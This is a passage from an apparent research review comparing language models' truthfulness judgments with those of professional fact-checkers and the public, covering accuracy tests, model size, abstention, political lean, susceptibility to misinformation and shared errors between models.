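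GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were both more accurate on claims from after their training cutoffs, although neither had a search tool. GPT-4o was right on 73% of earlier claims and 80% of later ones, while GPT-3.5 was right on 66% and 80%. Developers may have added later knowledge through further training, and newer claims may be easier. Saju and colleagues also tested claims from August 2024 to February 2025, and 1,970 of these could be verified only with information from after GPT-4o's cutoff. GPT-4o gave a verdict on 917 of them and was right on 84% of those. It presumably got many right because they sounded false, and most claims that fact-checkers select are false. Judging claims this way would fail on a true story that sounds unlikely.

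### Chatbots as people use them

The public uses finished chatbots, which have their own search tools and hidden instructions and tend to answer in paragraphs, all of which can change the result. In *@Grok Is This True?*, versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot that replies on X did. In tests from 2025 and 2026, finished chatbots' results ranged from perfect scores to failure on more than a third of questions.

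In September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, had spread false claims in 35% of their answers to questions about controversial news topics, up from 18% a year earlier. *Althea* (2026), a study of a fact-checking assistant, tested four general-purpose tools from about the same time on ten claims that had already been fact-checked, and they did much better. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, was right on all ten, Google's AI Mode on nine, and Perplexity on eight. Ordinary Google Search results also pointed to the right verdict on eight. With only ten claims, a difference of one or two between tools is not meaningful.

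Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026). Across all topics, the error rate was about 30%, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, with 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

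Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, published two tests in 2026. In an analysis dated August 28, it asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online (Full Fact, 2026). Several repeated misinformation, some even after Full Fact had published an article on the subject. A chatbot may therefore not find or use a fact-check that is available. In DeVerna's experiment, by contrast, software gave the model the right summary.

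The second test, published late in the year, was more favourable to the chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. The common faults were out-of-date figures, missing sources, and rules from one part of the UK presented as UK-wide.

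These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests count different things as failures. NewsGuard starts from false claims that are already spreading, so its questions are deliberately hard, and a chatbot that rejected every claim would get a perfect score. Full Fact's August analysis also concentrated on fresh falsehoods, when reliable coverage may be scarce and search results may mostly repeat the rumour. Fact-checks of the claims in *Althea* already existed, so a search tool could find them. Full Fact's 22 questions mostly concern official rules and figures, for which good sources exist, and the typical faulty answer left out a qualification, which PolitiFact might still rate Mostly True.

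Forum AI's figures depend on the length of the answers, because a single wrong date makes a whole answer count as inaccurate. If a chatbot makes ten separate claims in each answer, and each claim has a 96.5% chance of being right, about 30% of its answers will count as inaccurate.

A single round of questions can also give misleading results. Full Fact found a handful of cases in which a chatbot's answer to the same question changed materially from one day to another, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports different verdicts for identical requests. A chatbot tested once on each question could therefore fail a question one day and pass it the next, even if neither the chatbot nor the facts had changed.

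## How model size relates to closeness to human judgment

Larger models learn more facts than smaller ones, so one would expect them to judge truth better. Comparisons within families of recent models mostly show that larger models are more accurate and agree more with professional fact-checkers. But in the best-known early result on model size, from 2021, the largest models were the least truthful. There is little evidence on whether larger models also agree more with ordinary people.

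### Larger models and popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and another asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Models answered in a full sentence without consulting any sources. The researchers judged each answer and counted it as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "No comment" counted as truthful.

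The best model, the 175B version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while humans were truthful on 94%. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human answers, so nearly two thirds of the model's truthful answers were uninformative.

The human score comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. It therefore measures how well a careful person can answer using a search engine rather than what the public believes.

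The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, a set of openly available relatives of GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. GPT-3's answers to a question about smashing a mirror illustrate the trend. The smallest version's answer was only "You smash a mirror." A larger version's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest version's was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

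Lin and colleagues explain this by separating two sources of error. Sometimes a model has not learned its training text well enough. For example, GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812, when the correct answer is 152,643. Larger models learn the text better and make fewer mistakes of this kind. In other cases, the false answer is common in the training text, so larger models, which predict that text better, give it more often. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods.

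The way the TruthfulQA researchers chose their questions could also have produced the trend of larger models doing worse. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. However, they did not select questions against GPT-Neo/J, and its larger versions also did worse. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better. These results make it unlikely that the wording or the selection explains most of the trend.

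Small models' vague answers explain only part of why larger models did worse. The larger models also did worse when they had to choose between true and false answers instead of writing their own, although no model did significantly better than guessing.

The 2021 trend was found in models trained mainly to predict text. Lin and colleagues expected more progress from training models to give truthful answers than from making them larger. Models released soon afterwards, including InstructGPT and WebGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, scored better on the test but still well below the human participant. This kind of training can teach a model to reject a popular answer it would otherwise repeat. A high score from a model trained today would be harder to interpret because the questions and answers have been public since 2021.

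### Professional verdicts within one model family

Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ in little else. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, by Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, came fairly close by testing four of Meta's Llama 3 models. The models judged 17,856 statements by public figures that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and January 2024. In one condition they had no search results, and in the other they received up to ten web search results, with well-known US fact-checking sites filtered out. Each prompt included one worked example per rating.

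The researchers merged Pants on Fire with False, leaving five ratings. For the two-way test, they counted Half True as true.

| Model | Five ratings, closed-book (macro F1) | Five ratings, with search (macro F1) | Two ratings, closed-book (accuracy) | Two ratings, with search (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.20 | – | 50% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 54% | 59% |
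| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 68% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.35 | 71% | 73% |

The fairest comparison of model sizes is between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, which have the same training cutoff and were trained on the same amount of text. Without search, the 70B model was 14 points more accurate on the two-way test. The 3B model comes from a different release and was trained on 9 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, so its lower scores may not be due to size alone.

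Size also mattered more than search results. The 70B models did better without any evidence than the 8B model did with it.

On the five-level scale, however, even the best model scored only 0.35. As with GPT-4 in Quelle and Bovet's experiment, most of the noticeable improvement is in sorting true from false. A model with nine times as many parameters still cannot reliably predict whether PolitiFact's editors will rate a claim True or Mostly True.

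The paper's F1 scores for the two-way test are inconsistent with its accuracies. For the 3B model without search, the overall F1 is 0.62 and the accuracy is 0.50, although the two should be equal when each claim gets exactly one label. The gap between small and large models looks much narrower in the F1 scores than in the accuracies.

The paper's scores do not support its conclusion that larger models gain most from evidence. On a three-level version of the test, search raised macro F1 by 0.07 for the 3B model and by less than 0.03 for the two 70B models.

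DeVerna and colleagues' results suggest that how much size helps depends on what the model has to do. GPT-4o mini, presumably much smaller than GPT-4o, scored 0.03 lower closed-book and 0.19 lower with web search, which requires a model to write queries and weigh the results. When the prompt contained summaries that ended with PolitiFact's verdict, the gap shrank to 0.01. Size still mattered for the smallest model in that experiment, which did poorly even with the verdicts in its prompt.

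### When a small model with special training does better

In *When Scale Meets Diversity*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) report that a small model beat several far larger ones on X-Fact, a collection of 31,189 claims in 25 languages from fact-checking sites, with seven labels that include "complicated" and "other". The small model, XLM-R, has 270 million parameters and assigns labels to text but does not write answers. The researchers fine-tuned it on 19,079 labelled claims with evidence, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.58. The best of three general-purpose models with 7 to 12 billion parameters reached 0.17.

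Fine-tuning gives a model thousands of examples of how particular fact-checkers use their labels, and making the model larger does not. Part of XLM-R's advantage seems to depend on its familiarity with those fact-checkers. Its score fell to 0.48 on claims from sites that were not in its training set, and to 0.43 on claims in new languages. A model can learn that a certain site labels most claims "false" without learning anything about the claims. Its verdicts would then agree more often with the professionals' without necessarily being more accurate.

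The size of the gap is suspicious, however. Given the training data's mix of labels, random guessing would earn a macro F1 of roughly 0.12. The larger models were barely better than that, even after the researchers fine-tuned them on the same claims with LoRA, a method that uses less compute and adjusts only a small set of added weights. When given evidence, the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B was right on 39.5% of the test claims. Always answering "false" would probably have done about as well, since that label made up 39.4% of the training set.

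Shcharbakova and colleagues updated all of XLM-R's weights but few of the larger models', and they leave open whether their software misread some of the larger models' answers. Their study therefore shows that a small specialized model can learn fact-checkers' labels well, but it is a poor measure of how much a larger model could learn from the same training.

Sahitaj and colleagues got a different result on English claims when they fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, another small model that assigns labels. Given the claim, its context, the speaker and the search results, it scored 0.32 on five ratings and 0.70 on two. Llama 3.3 70B, without fine-tuning, scored 0.36 and 0.72 in the same comparison, and the smaller Llama models were roughly level with ModernBERT. Fine-tuning therefore seems able to make up for much of a difference in size, but a large enough general model can still score higher,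 at least in English and on one organisation's scale.

### Larger models give fewer verdicts

A model can avoid mistakes by declining to answer, and larger models have often declined more than smaller ones. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. The claims came from 174 fact-checking organisations, and the researchers kept only those rated simply "true" or "false". Three of the four prompts imitated ordinary users, with a question such as "Is this true?" in the language of the claim. The fourth told the model to act as a professional fact-checker.

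The researchers sorted the answers into "true", "false" and "other". An answer that said "probably" or "partly" counted as "other". They then calculated two figures:

- the certainty rate, which is the share of all claims that received a definite verdict;
- selective accuracy, which is the share of those definite verdicts that were correct.

Llama 2 7B, one of the smallest models, gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims but was right on only about 60% of those. GPT-4o was right on up to 89% of the claims it judged, but it sometimes gave a definite verdict on fewer than 40% of claims. Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability and skilled people underestimate theirs.

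Which model is more useful depends on how serious a mistake would be. If both pairs of figures held for the same 100 claims, Llama would give about 53 correct verdicts and 35 wrong ones. GPT-4o would give about 36 correct and 4 wrong, and leave 60 claims undecided. Saju and colleagues found the same trade-off between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

The measurements do not fully support the comparison with human overconfidence. The certainty rate measures how often a model gives a definite verdict, which developers can change through training and users can change through prompts. The fact-checker prompt, for example, made the smaller models give definite verdicts much more often. The contrast is also partly between companies, since the small models came from Meta and Mistral and most of the cautious ones from OpenAI. The reasoning model o1-preview did not fit the pattern of capable models being more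 hesitant. It gave a definite verdict on 72% of claims and was right on 84% of those.

The larger models were even less likely to give a verdict on claims about the Global South. Their certainty rates were 22–28% lower for these claims than for claims about the Global North. This group included Llama 2 70B, while the rates for Llama 2 7B and 13B were about 12% lower. Accuracy on the claims the models did judge was 6–12% lower for five of them, small and large, and 3.9% lower for GPT-4o, a difference that could be due to chance. A fact-checking organisation in Pakistan or Argentina that switched to a larger model might therefore get more accurate verdicts, but on fewer of its claims.

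Larger models also decline more often than smaller ones to rate whole news sites. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, last updated February 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sources and asked them to rate each source's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they did not know it. Within each company's family, the larger models answered −1 more often, especially for little-known sites.

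This caution seems justified. When Yang and Menczer checked the responses for 200 sources by hand, the smaller models in each family made obvious errors more often, such as rating a site they had failed to identify. Size did not prevent every mix-up, though. Five of the nine models mistook the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials.

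Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings of news sources with a combined score from six sets of expert ratings, using the 3,077 sources that every model rated. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.51 for the 70B version and 0.53 for the 405B version. Most of the improvement came between 8B and 70B, and the further sixfold increase in size added only 0.02.

The models agreed much more with one another than with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.79 between models and 0.50 between models and experts. In an August 2024 version with eight models, Yang and Menczer reported averages of 0.81 and 0.59.

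### Size, generation and training

Many comparisons between small and large models also compare old models with new ones, or one company's training with another's. Leading laboratories generally do not publish the parameter counts of their commercial models, so researchers have to guess their size. Yang and Menczer, for example, ranked OpenAI's models by price and response time. They left the reasoning model o1-mini out of the ranking because its design differed, and it made more plain errors than any other model they tested.

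James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* gives the results by release date, and the newer models start with GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

| Models | True statements judged correctly | False statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o | 84.8% | 71.5% |
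| GPT-4o and later | 91.1% | 91.5% |

The improvement was much greater for false statements. If each row described a single judge, discernment (d′) would rise from about 1.6 to 2.7, and the response threshold (c) would move from −0.23 to almost zero. The older models leaned towards "true", while the newer ones had no overall lean. A model that loses this truth bias becomes less similar, in that respect, to people who still have it.

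However, release date doesn't measure size. The newer models may include larger ones, but their developers also had better data and training methods. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 15 models, compared Llama models of different sizes and found no consistent link between size and performance. Its questions also tested whether models can distinguish what someone knows from what they merely believe, and more factual knowledge would not necessarily help with that.

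The experiment by Sahitaj and colleagues also included two models of the same size, 70B, from different releases. Llama 3.3 was 2 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 on the two-way test without search and 4 points more accurate with search. With five ratings and no search, the two were equally accurate. In this family, going from 8B to 70B mattered more than going from one release to the next. But those releases had the same training cutoff, and a gap of several years between models could easily matter more than a difference in size.

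### Lay judgments

A larger model can agree with ordinary people more often simply because it is more accurate. In YouGov's survey, respondents classified an average of 13 of the 20 headlines correctly, or 65%. If a model's mistakes are unrelated to those of a typical respondent, the formula for expected overlap gives 54.5% agreement for a model that is right 65% of the time and 63.5% for one that is right 95% of the time. Error consistency is zero in both cases. Agreement can't exceed 65% unless the model also shares some of the respondent's mistakes. If a study reports only that agreement rises with model size, the increase may therefore reflect better accuracy rather than more humanlike judgment.

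As the older models in *TruthfulQA* grew larger, they may have come closer to the judgments of some members of the public by repeating more of those people's mistakes. Lin and colleagues did not measure this, because they did not ask a sample of the public the same questions.

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* covers public opinion and three models of different sizes. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's credibility ratings and those of experts and survey respondents.

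| Judge | US experts' ratings | US public | German outlets: experts' ratings | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Experts | – | 0.70 | – | 0.77 |

For German outlets, Mixtral, the smallest of the three models, was closest to the public and furthest from the experts. For US outlets, Mixtral was closest to the experts, and the largest model was slightly closer to the public than the other two. The study covers only 27 US and 20 German outlets, so differences of this size between models could be due to chance. The models also come from three developers, and the researchers asked them for ratings on a different scale for each human source. At most, the table shows that a larger model is not always closer to public opinion.

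In the labelling experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, Mistral 7B, a small and old model, did worse than the other models, which suggests that size or a newer design helps up to a point. But the experiment did not involve judging whether anything was true.

None of these studies tested several sizes of one model family and a sample of the public on the same claims. Llama 3.1 would suit such a test because Meta offers it in three sizes with published parameter counts (8B, 70B and 405B). Researchers would need to report error consistency as well as agreement. They would also need to count undecided answers separately, because the larger versions may give fewer verdicts.

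## Why large models show error patterns of their own

When a model and the public disagree about a claim, the model's verdict may reflect information that most people lack or a mistake that few people would make. Several causes could produce such differences, and each would lead to a different pattern of errors. The causes are hard to separate because more than one may affect a single verdict.

### Knowing more than the public

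Large models learn from far more text than anyone could read. If knowledge were the only difference between models and the public, the two would disagree mainly on claims that the public gets wrong. A model that had learned the Rutgers ranking, for example, would accept the Florida claim about prekindergarten even if most survey respondents doubted it.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, tested how much having learned a fact helps a model detect misinformation that contradicts it. They altered facts from Wikidata, an online database, and had Llama 3 70B write passages that presented the false versions as true. They gave each model a multiple-choice question to test whether it had learned the original fact, and asked it whether the passage was misinformation. When a passage contradicted a single fact, Llama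 3 70B flagged it 75% of the time if it had learned the fact and 65% if it had not. The figures were 57% and 44% for Qwen2.5 72B, and 91% and 88% for GPT-4o.

Having learned the relevant facts helped all twelve models flag false passages, but most also flagged many false passages about facts they had not learned. Peng and colleagues think these models detected inconsistencies in the text. A general tendency to flag passages could also explain this result, because the scores cover only false passages, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

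### Judging news sites by reputation

A model may also judge a claim by its source or wording without checking what the claim says. The most detailed comparison of how models and people reach their verdicts concerns whole news sites. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (PNAS, 2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six models, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Llama 3.1 405B, the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models had no web search, and the prompt did not define "reliable".

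The models correctly identified 85–97% of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini classified 32% of the reliable sites as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The researchers also compared the models with ratings from a second organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered 916 of the sites. The same two models stood out again, classifying about three quarters of the medium-credibility sites as unreliable. Both therefore seem to have a high threshold for classifying a site as reliable. A homepage also leaves out much of what NewsGuard assesses, so it is understandable that models misclassify some reliable sites.

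The models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers compared equal-sized groups by repeatedly sampling 40 sites for each combination of political leaning and reliability.

In another test, the models saw only a site's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it could read the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address and 0.79 with the homepage. The models could evidently judge many sites from what they had learned about them in training, or from the wording of the address.

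Loru and colleagues then compared a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 Italian-speaking adults (average age 28) in a laboratory in Rome. Each participant chose and ranked five of six criteria for judging a news site, then browsed six Italian sites, read up to two articles on each, and decided whether each site was reliable. The system went through the same steps. Participants judged 37 sites in all, and the system could open 27 of them.

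The participants' verdicts did not meaningfully correspond to NewsGuard's. The Gemini system correctly identified every unreliable site but also rejected many of the reliable ones. It gave an unreliable rating to 77% of the sites that people considered reliable.

That last figure may mostly come from a difference in the threshold for calling a site unreliable. A system that calls most sites unreliable will agree with nearly all of people's "unreliable" ratings and very few of their "reliable" ones, even if it judges sites for the same reasons they do. The participants were also a weak baseline for lay judgment, since the researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts and gave each 15 to 20 minutes for the whole session.

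People and the model both ranked factual accuracy first among the criteria. The model consistently placed transparency about ownership in its top three, while people often put it last and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The model's rankings also varied less than the participants', but this is expected when one model answers many times and 50 people answer once each.

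### The epistemia argument

Loru and colleagues conclude that models can match expert ratings without judging as experts do. They suggest that models rely on word associations and statistical patterns, and they use "epistemia" to mean the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. Part of their evidence comes from the keywords models gave to explain their ratings. Models often used terms such as "local news" for reliable sites and "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. Keywords that only summarised a site's content differed much less between reliable and unreliable sites.

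*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, stated as a finding that such associations replace contextual reasoning. The version published in PNAS says only that models "may rely" on them. The more cautious wording is justified, because the experiments recorded the models' answers but not how the models reached them.

Walter Quattrociocchi, who took part in the PNAS study and made a similar case in Scientific American, develops the argument further in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025). The paper describes text generation as a walk through a network of words, in which learned probabilities determine each step. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues argue that nothing in this process separates a true continuation from a false one. In their view, making a model larger adds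 "coverage and interpolation, not epistemic access", and giving it a search tool makes it more convincing but not more knowledgeable.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues list seven differences between models and people, including experience, causal reasoning and the ability to notice one's own errors. Some of these differences predict particular mistakes. For example, a model that has never heard a tone of voice should often miss sarcasm, as the models in the experiment by Wojtczak and colleagues did with one post. Their general claim about epistemia is harder to test, because they hold that it persists even when a model's answers are accurate and its confidence is well judged. If so, no result about error rates could refute the claim. The claim also doesn't explain why models would wrongly reject more right-leaning sites than left-leaning ones.

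The result with web addresses is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a source's reputation can be good evidence of whether a claim is true. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) distinguishes verification from testimony. A reader can verify a mathematical proof by following its steps, so the author's identity doesn't matter. With testimony, the reader has to consider whether the source has relevant expertise or a reason to deceive. For readers, most news claims are testimony. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* recommends judging the outlet when a claim is too new for anyone to have checked it.

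Reputation is especially relevant in the PNAS study because a site's reliability depends largely on its record. A model that relies on what it has learned about that record is using the right kind of evidence, even if it ignores the homepage. Relying on reputation would be a mistake when judging a single article or a site that has changed since the model was trained.

People also rely on surface cues. In the Rome experiment, lay participants gave more weight to style and matched the experts less well than the model did. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that people verify claims while models judge by appearances.

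The models' keywords don't show how they reached their ratings either, because a model generates its explanation the same way as any other text, and the words it lists may not be the ones that affected the rating. Research on models' internal workings is more relevant to the claim that they cannot represent truth, but Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, describe whether they can as still an open question. To test directly whether models rely on reputation, researchers could keep a homepage the same and change only the outlet's name.

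Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in their reply *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning that fluent answers can pass for knowledge, but object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has the support of a whole society with a model cut off from its search tools, its users and the organisation that runs it. They also think the argument idealises people, who often misjudge their own certainty and fail to suspend judgment when they should. In their account, human knowledge becomes reliable mainly because records, replication and review expose individuals' mistakes. Astronomers can likewise learn from a telescope, which perceives nothing, because they have procedures for checking and interpreting what it shows.

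The Rome experiment supports part of this reply. NewsGuard's journalists apply written criteria, and individuals who spent a few minutes on each site did not come close to reproducing the journalists' ratings. But Cabitza and Colombo do not show that models verify anything. They shift the question to whether the people and organisations around a model check its answers.

### Cues that carry no information

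Stronger evidence of a fault comes from experiments that change only one irrelevant detail. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) gave six models identical statements and varied only the gender implied by the speaker's job title. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model and the versions compared. A speaker's gender has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so greater knowledge cannot explain these changes. In five of the six models, the changes also went in one direction more often than expected by chance. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B called statements false slightly more often when the job title implied a man.

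Models can also miss plain signs in the text that a source is unreliable. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested models on sources with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow to be real. Three Claude models questioned sources with that flaw in only 15–29% of cases, and even then they still endorsed the source about half to three quarters of the time. With two other kinds of statistical flaw, they questioned the source in at most 6.3% of cases.

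This comes closer than the PNAS study to showing that models can rely on plausible presentation instead of verifying claims. Still, many lay readers would miss the same flaws, so it doesn't show a difference between models and the public. Asking models to be more suspicious may not help. When a prompt asked them to review a single source, they all found fault with every valid claim as well.

### Political lean

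A model could pick up a political lean from its training text. If right-leaning sites often appear in that text alongside extremist language or accusations of misinformation, the model could learn to treat right-leaning outlets as unreliable. It would then reject too many reliable right-leaning outlets and trust too many unreliable left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues favour this explanation and warn against reading their results as proof of partisan preferences. An earlier version of their paper reports the same asymmetry when models saw no page content, so the language on the homepages cannot be the whole cause.

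Later training may also contribute to these error patterns. Developers often train a language model to give answers that are scored highly by a second model, called a reward model. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on each of four collections of facts to prefer true statements to false ones. They then had these models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Eleven of the 12 models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

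The researchers could not find the cause. They had removed the very few training facts that were political. A simple program that learned only from short sequences of words showed a similar lean for one collection but not for the other three, so writing style probably doesn't explain most of the result.

The reward models trained on facts leaned left most strongly on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and they preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. This pattern is hard to explain by accuracy alone, though left-leaning statements may sometimes be closer to the scientific evidence, for instance on climate change. The political statements were mostly opinions, written by GPT-3.5, so a higher score for one of them does not by itself show that a model misjudged a factual claim.

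Other studies find a political lean but don't show that it affects truthfulness judgments. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models as writing assistants and found that all of them were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on most of 20 US issues. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) asked models questions that contained false assumptions about German parties. When a GPT model firmly knew the correct answer, it rejected 57% of the false assumptions about the far-right AfD and 52% about the far-left Die Linke. These were the two highest rates, so the model seems to have rejected false assumptions more often when a party was further from the centre, which a simple left–right lean would not produce.

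### Caution and agreeableness

Later stages of training can also make a model hesitant or compliant. A hesitant model gives fewer verdicts than people do, regardless of the information it has learned. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that Llama 3.1, without outside evidence, answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims. The paper cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 withheld a verdict on only 1–8% of claims. The two studies used different claims, so training may explain only part of the difference.

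A compliant model should accept what its user supplies, even when it has learned otherwise. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested this with questions that each model had already answered correctly on its own. They then showed the model a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer and measured how often it switched to that answer. The paragraph appeared in one of three places:

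- in the same user message as the question;
- in a separate message from the user;
- in an earlier message that seemed to come from the model itself, in the role of assistant.

Han and colleagues tested four openly available models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, all four switched most often when the false paragraph seemed to come from the assistant. After tuning, all but Qwen2.5-7B switched most often when it came in a separate user message. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for which the researchers had no untuned versions, also relied more on the user's text than on the assistant's.

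The researchers compared the same models before and after tuning, so this is good evidence that tuning changes which text a model relies on most. It is weaker evidence about how models judge claims, because a model might reasonably answer from a supplied document, as in a reading test, even though the last message always asked for the correct answer.

The gap between the user's and the assistant's text generally narrowed as the false text grew from one paragraph to three. A warning about misinformation in the instructions made the two OpenAI models switch less often but had no significant effect on the other four. Someone who pastes a false article into a chatbot and asks about it may therefore get a different verdict from someone who asks about the same claim without the article.

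### Training cutoffs and personal experience

Models should make more errors on claims about events after their training cutoff, and web search should remove most of these extra errors. People fall behind on the news too, but at different times and on different subjects, while a model's gap is the same for all its users. The evidence that models do worse on later events is mixed. In *CANDY*, GPT-4o did slightly worse on questions from after its cutoff, but Saju and colleagues found it more accurate on newer claims.

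Peng and colleagues included passages with incorrect dates, and GPT-4o flagged about 99% of those that concerned a single fact. But the researchers had set these false claims in the future, so GPT-4o may have flagged them based on the date alone. The result is weak evidence of how a model handles a real event it has not learned about.

Models also lack a person's own history of hearing a claim. People tend to believe a statement more after hearing it several times, whether or not it is true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Because people have heard different rumours, their errors should vary from person to person. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that people remember specific events along with their time and setting. Someone may discount a rumour, for example, because they remember hearing it from an unreliable neighbour.

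Repetition can affect models too, since according to *TruthfulQA*, they repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text. Every run of a model reflects the same training text, so if this explanation is right, a thousand people should disagree with one another much more than a thousand runs of one model do. The low agreement among crowd workers fits this prediction, but carelessness and unclear rating scales would also lower agreement. A better test would be to show some false headlines repeatedly to both people and models and measure how much their belief in each headline changes.

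### Errors that models share

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may learn the same misconceptions. Their judgments would then be more like one another's than like people's. Yang and Menczer found this pattern when they compared models' ratings of news sources with experts' ratings. But overall agreement between models is weak evidence of shared errors, because two models also agree when both are right.

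Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. They used answers from two public leaderboards to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
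| Same wrong answer, if both chose at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42% | 60% |

Pairs of models from the same company or built on the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. On the second leaderboard, their estimates imply that two models from different companies would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% if both were one standard deviation below. The difference was much smaller on the first leaderboard.

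Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a new measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It builds on error consistency, which counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. CAPA counts them as agreement only if they are the same, and it can also use the probability each model gives to each answer.

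The formula is the same as for kappa, but the two kinds of agreement in it are calculated differently. For each question, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement assumes that each model keeps its average probability of being right and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options per question, this gives

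chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ 3

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' average probabilities of choosing the correct option.

Suppose two models answer 100 such questions with complete confidence and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10. Their error consistency is 0.38 regardless of which wrong answers they give. Their CAPA is 0.37 if they choose the same wrong answer on eight of those ten questions, and 0.22 if they do so on three.

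Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so difficulty does not explain most of the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that both shared text and similar later training contribute to it.

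Neither study proves that better models share more misconceptions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people might choose the same ones, but neither study gave the questions to people. Models can also appear to share errors when the answer key is wrong, because accurate models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. A fact-checker's mistaken verdict would have the same effect in a study of misinformation.

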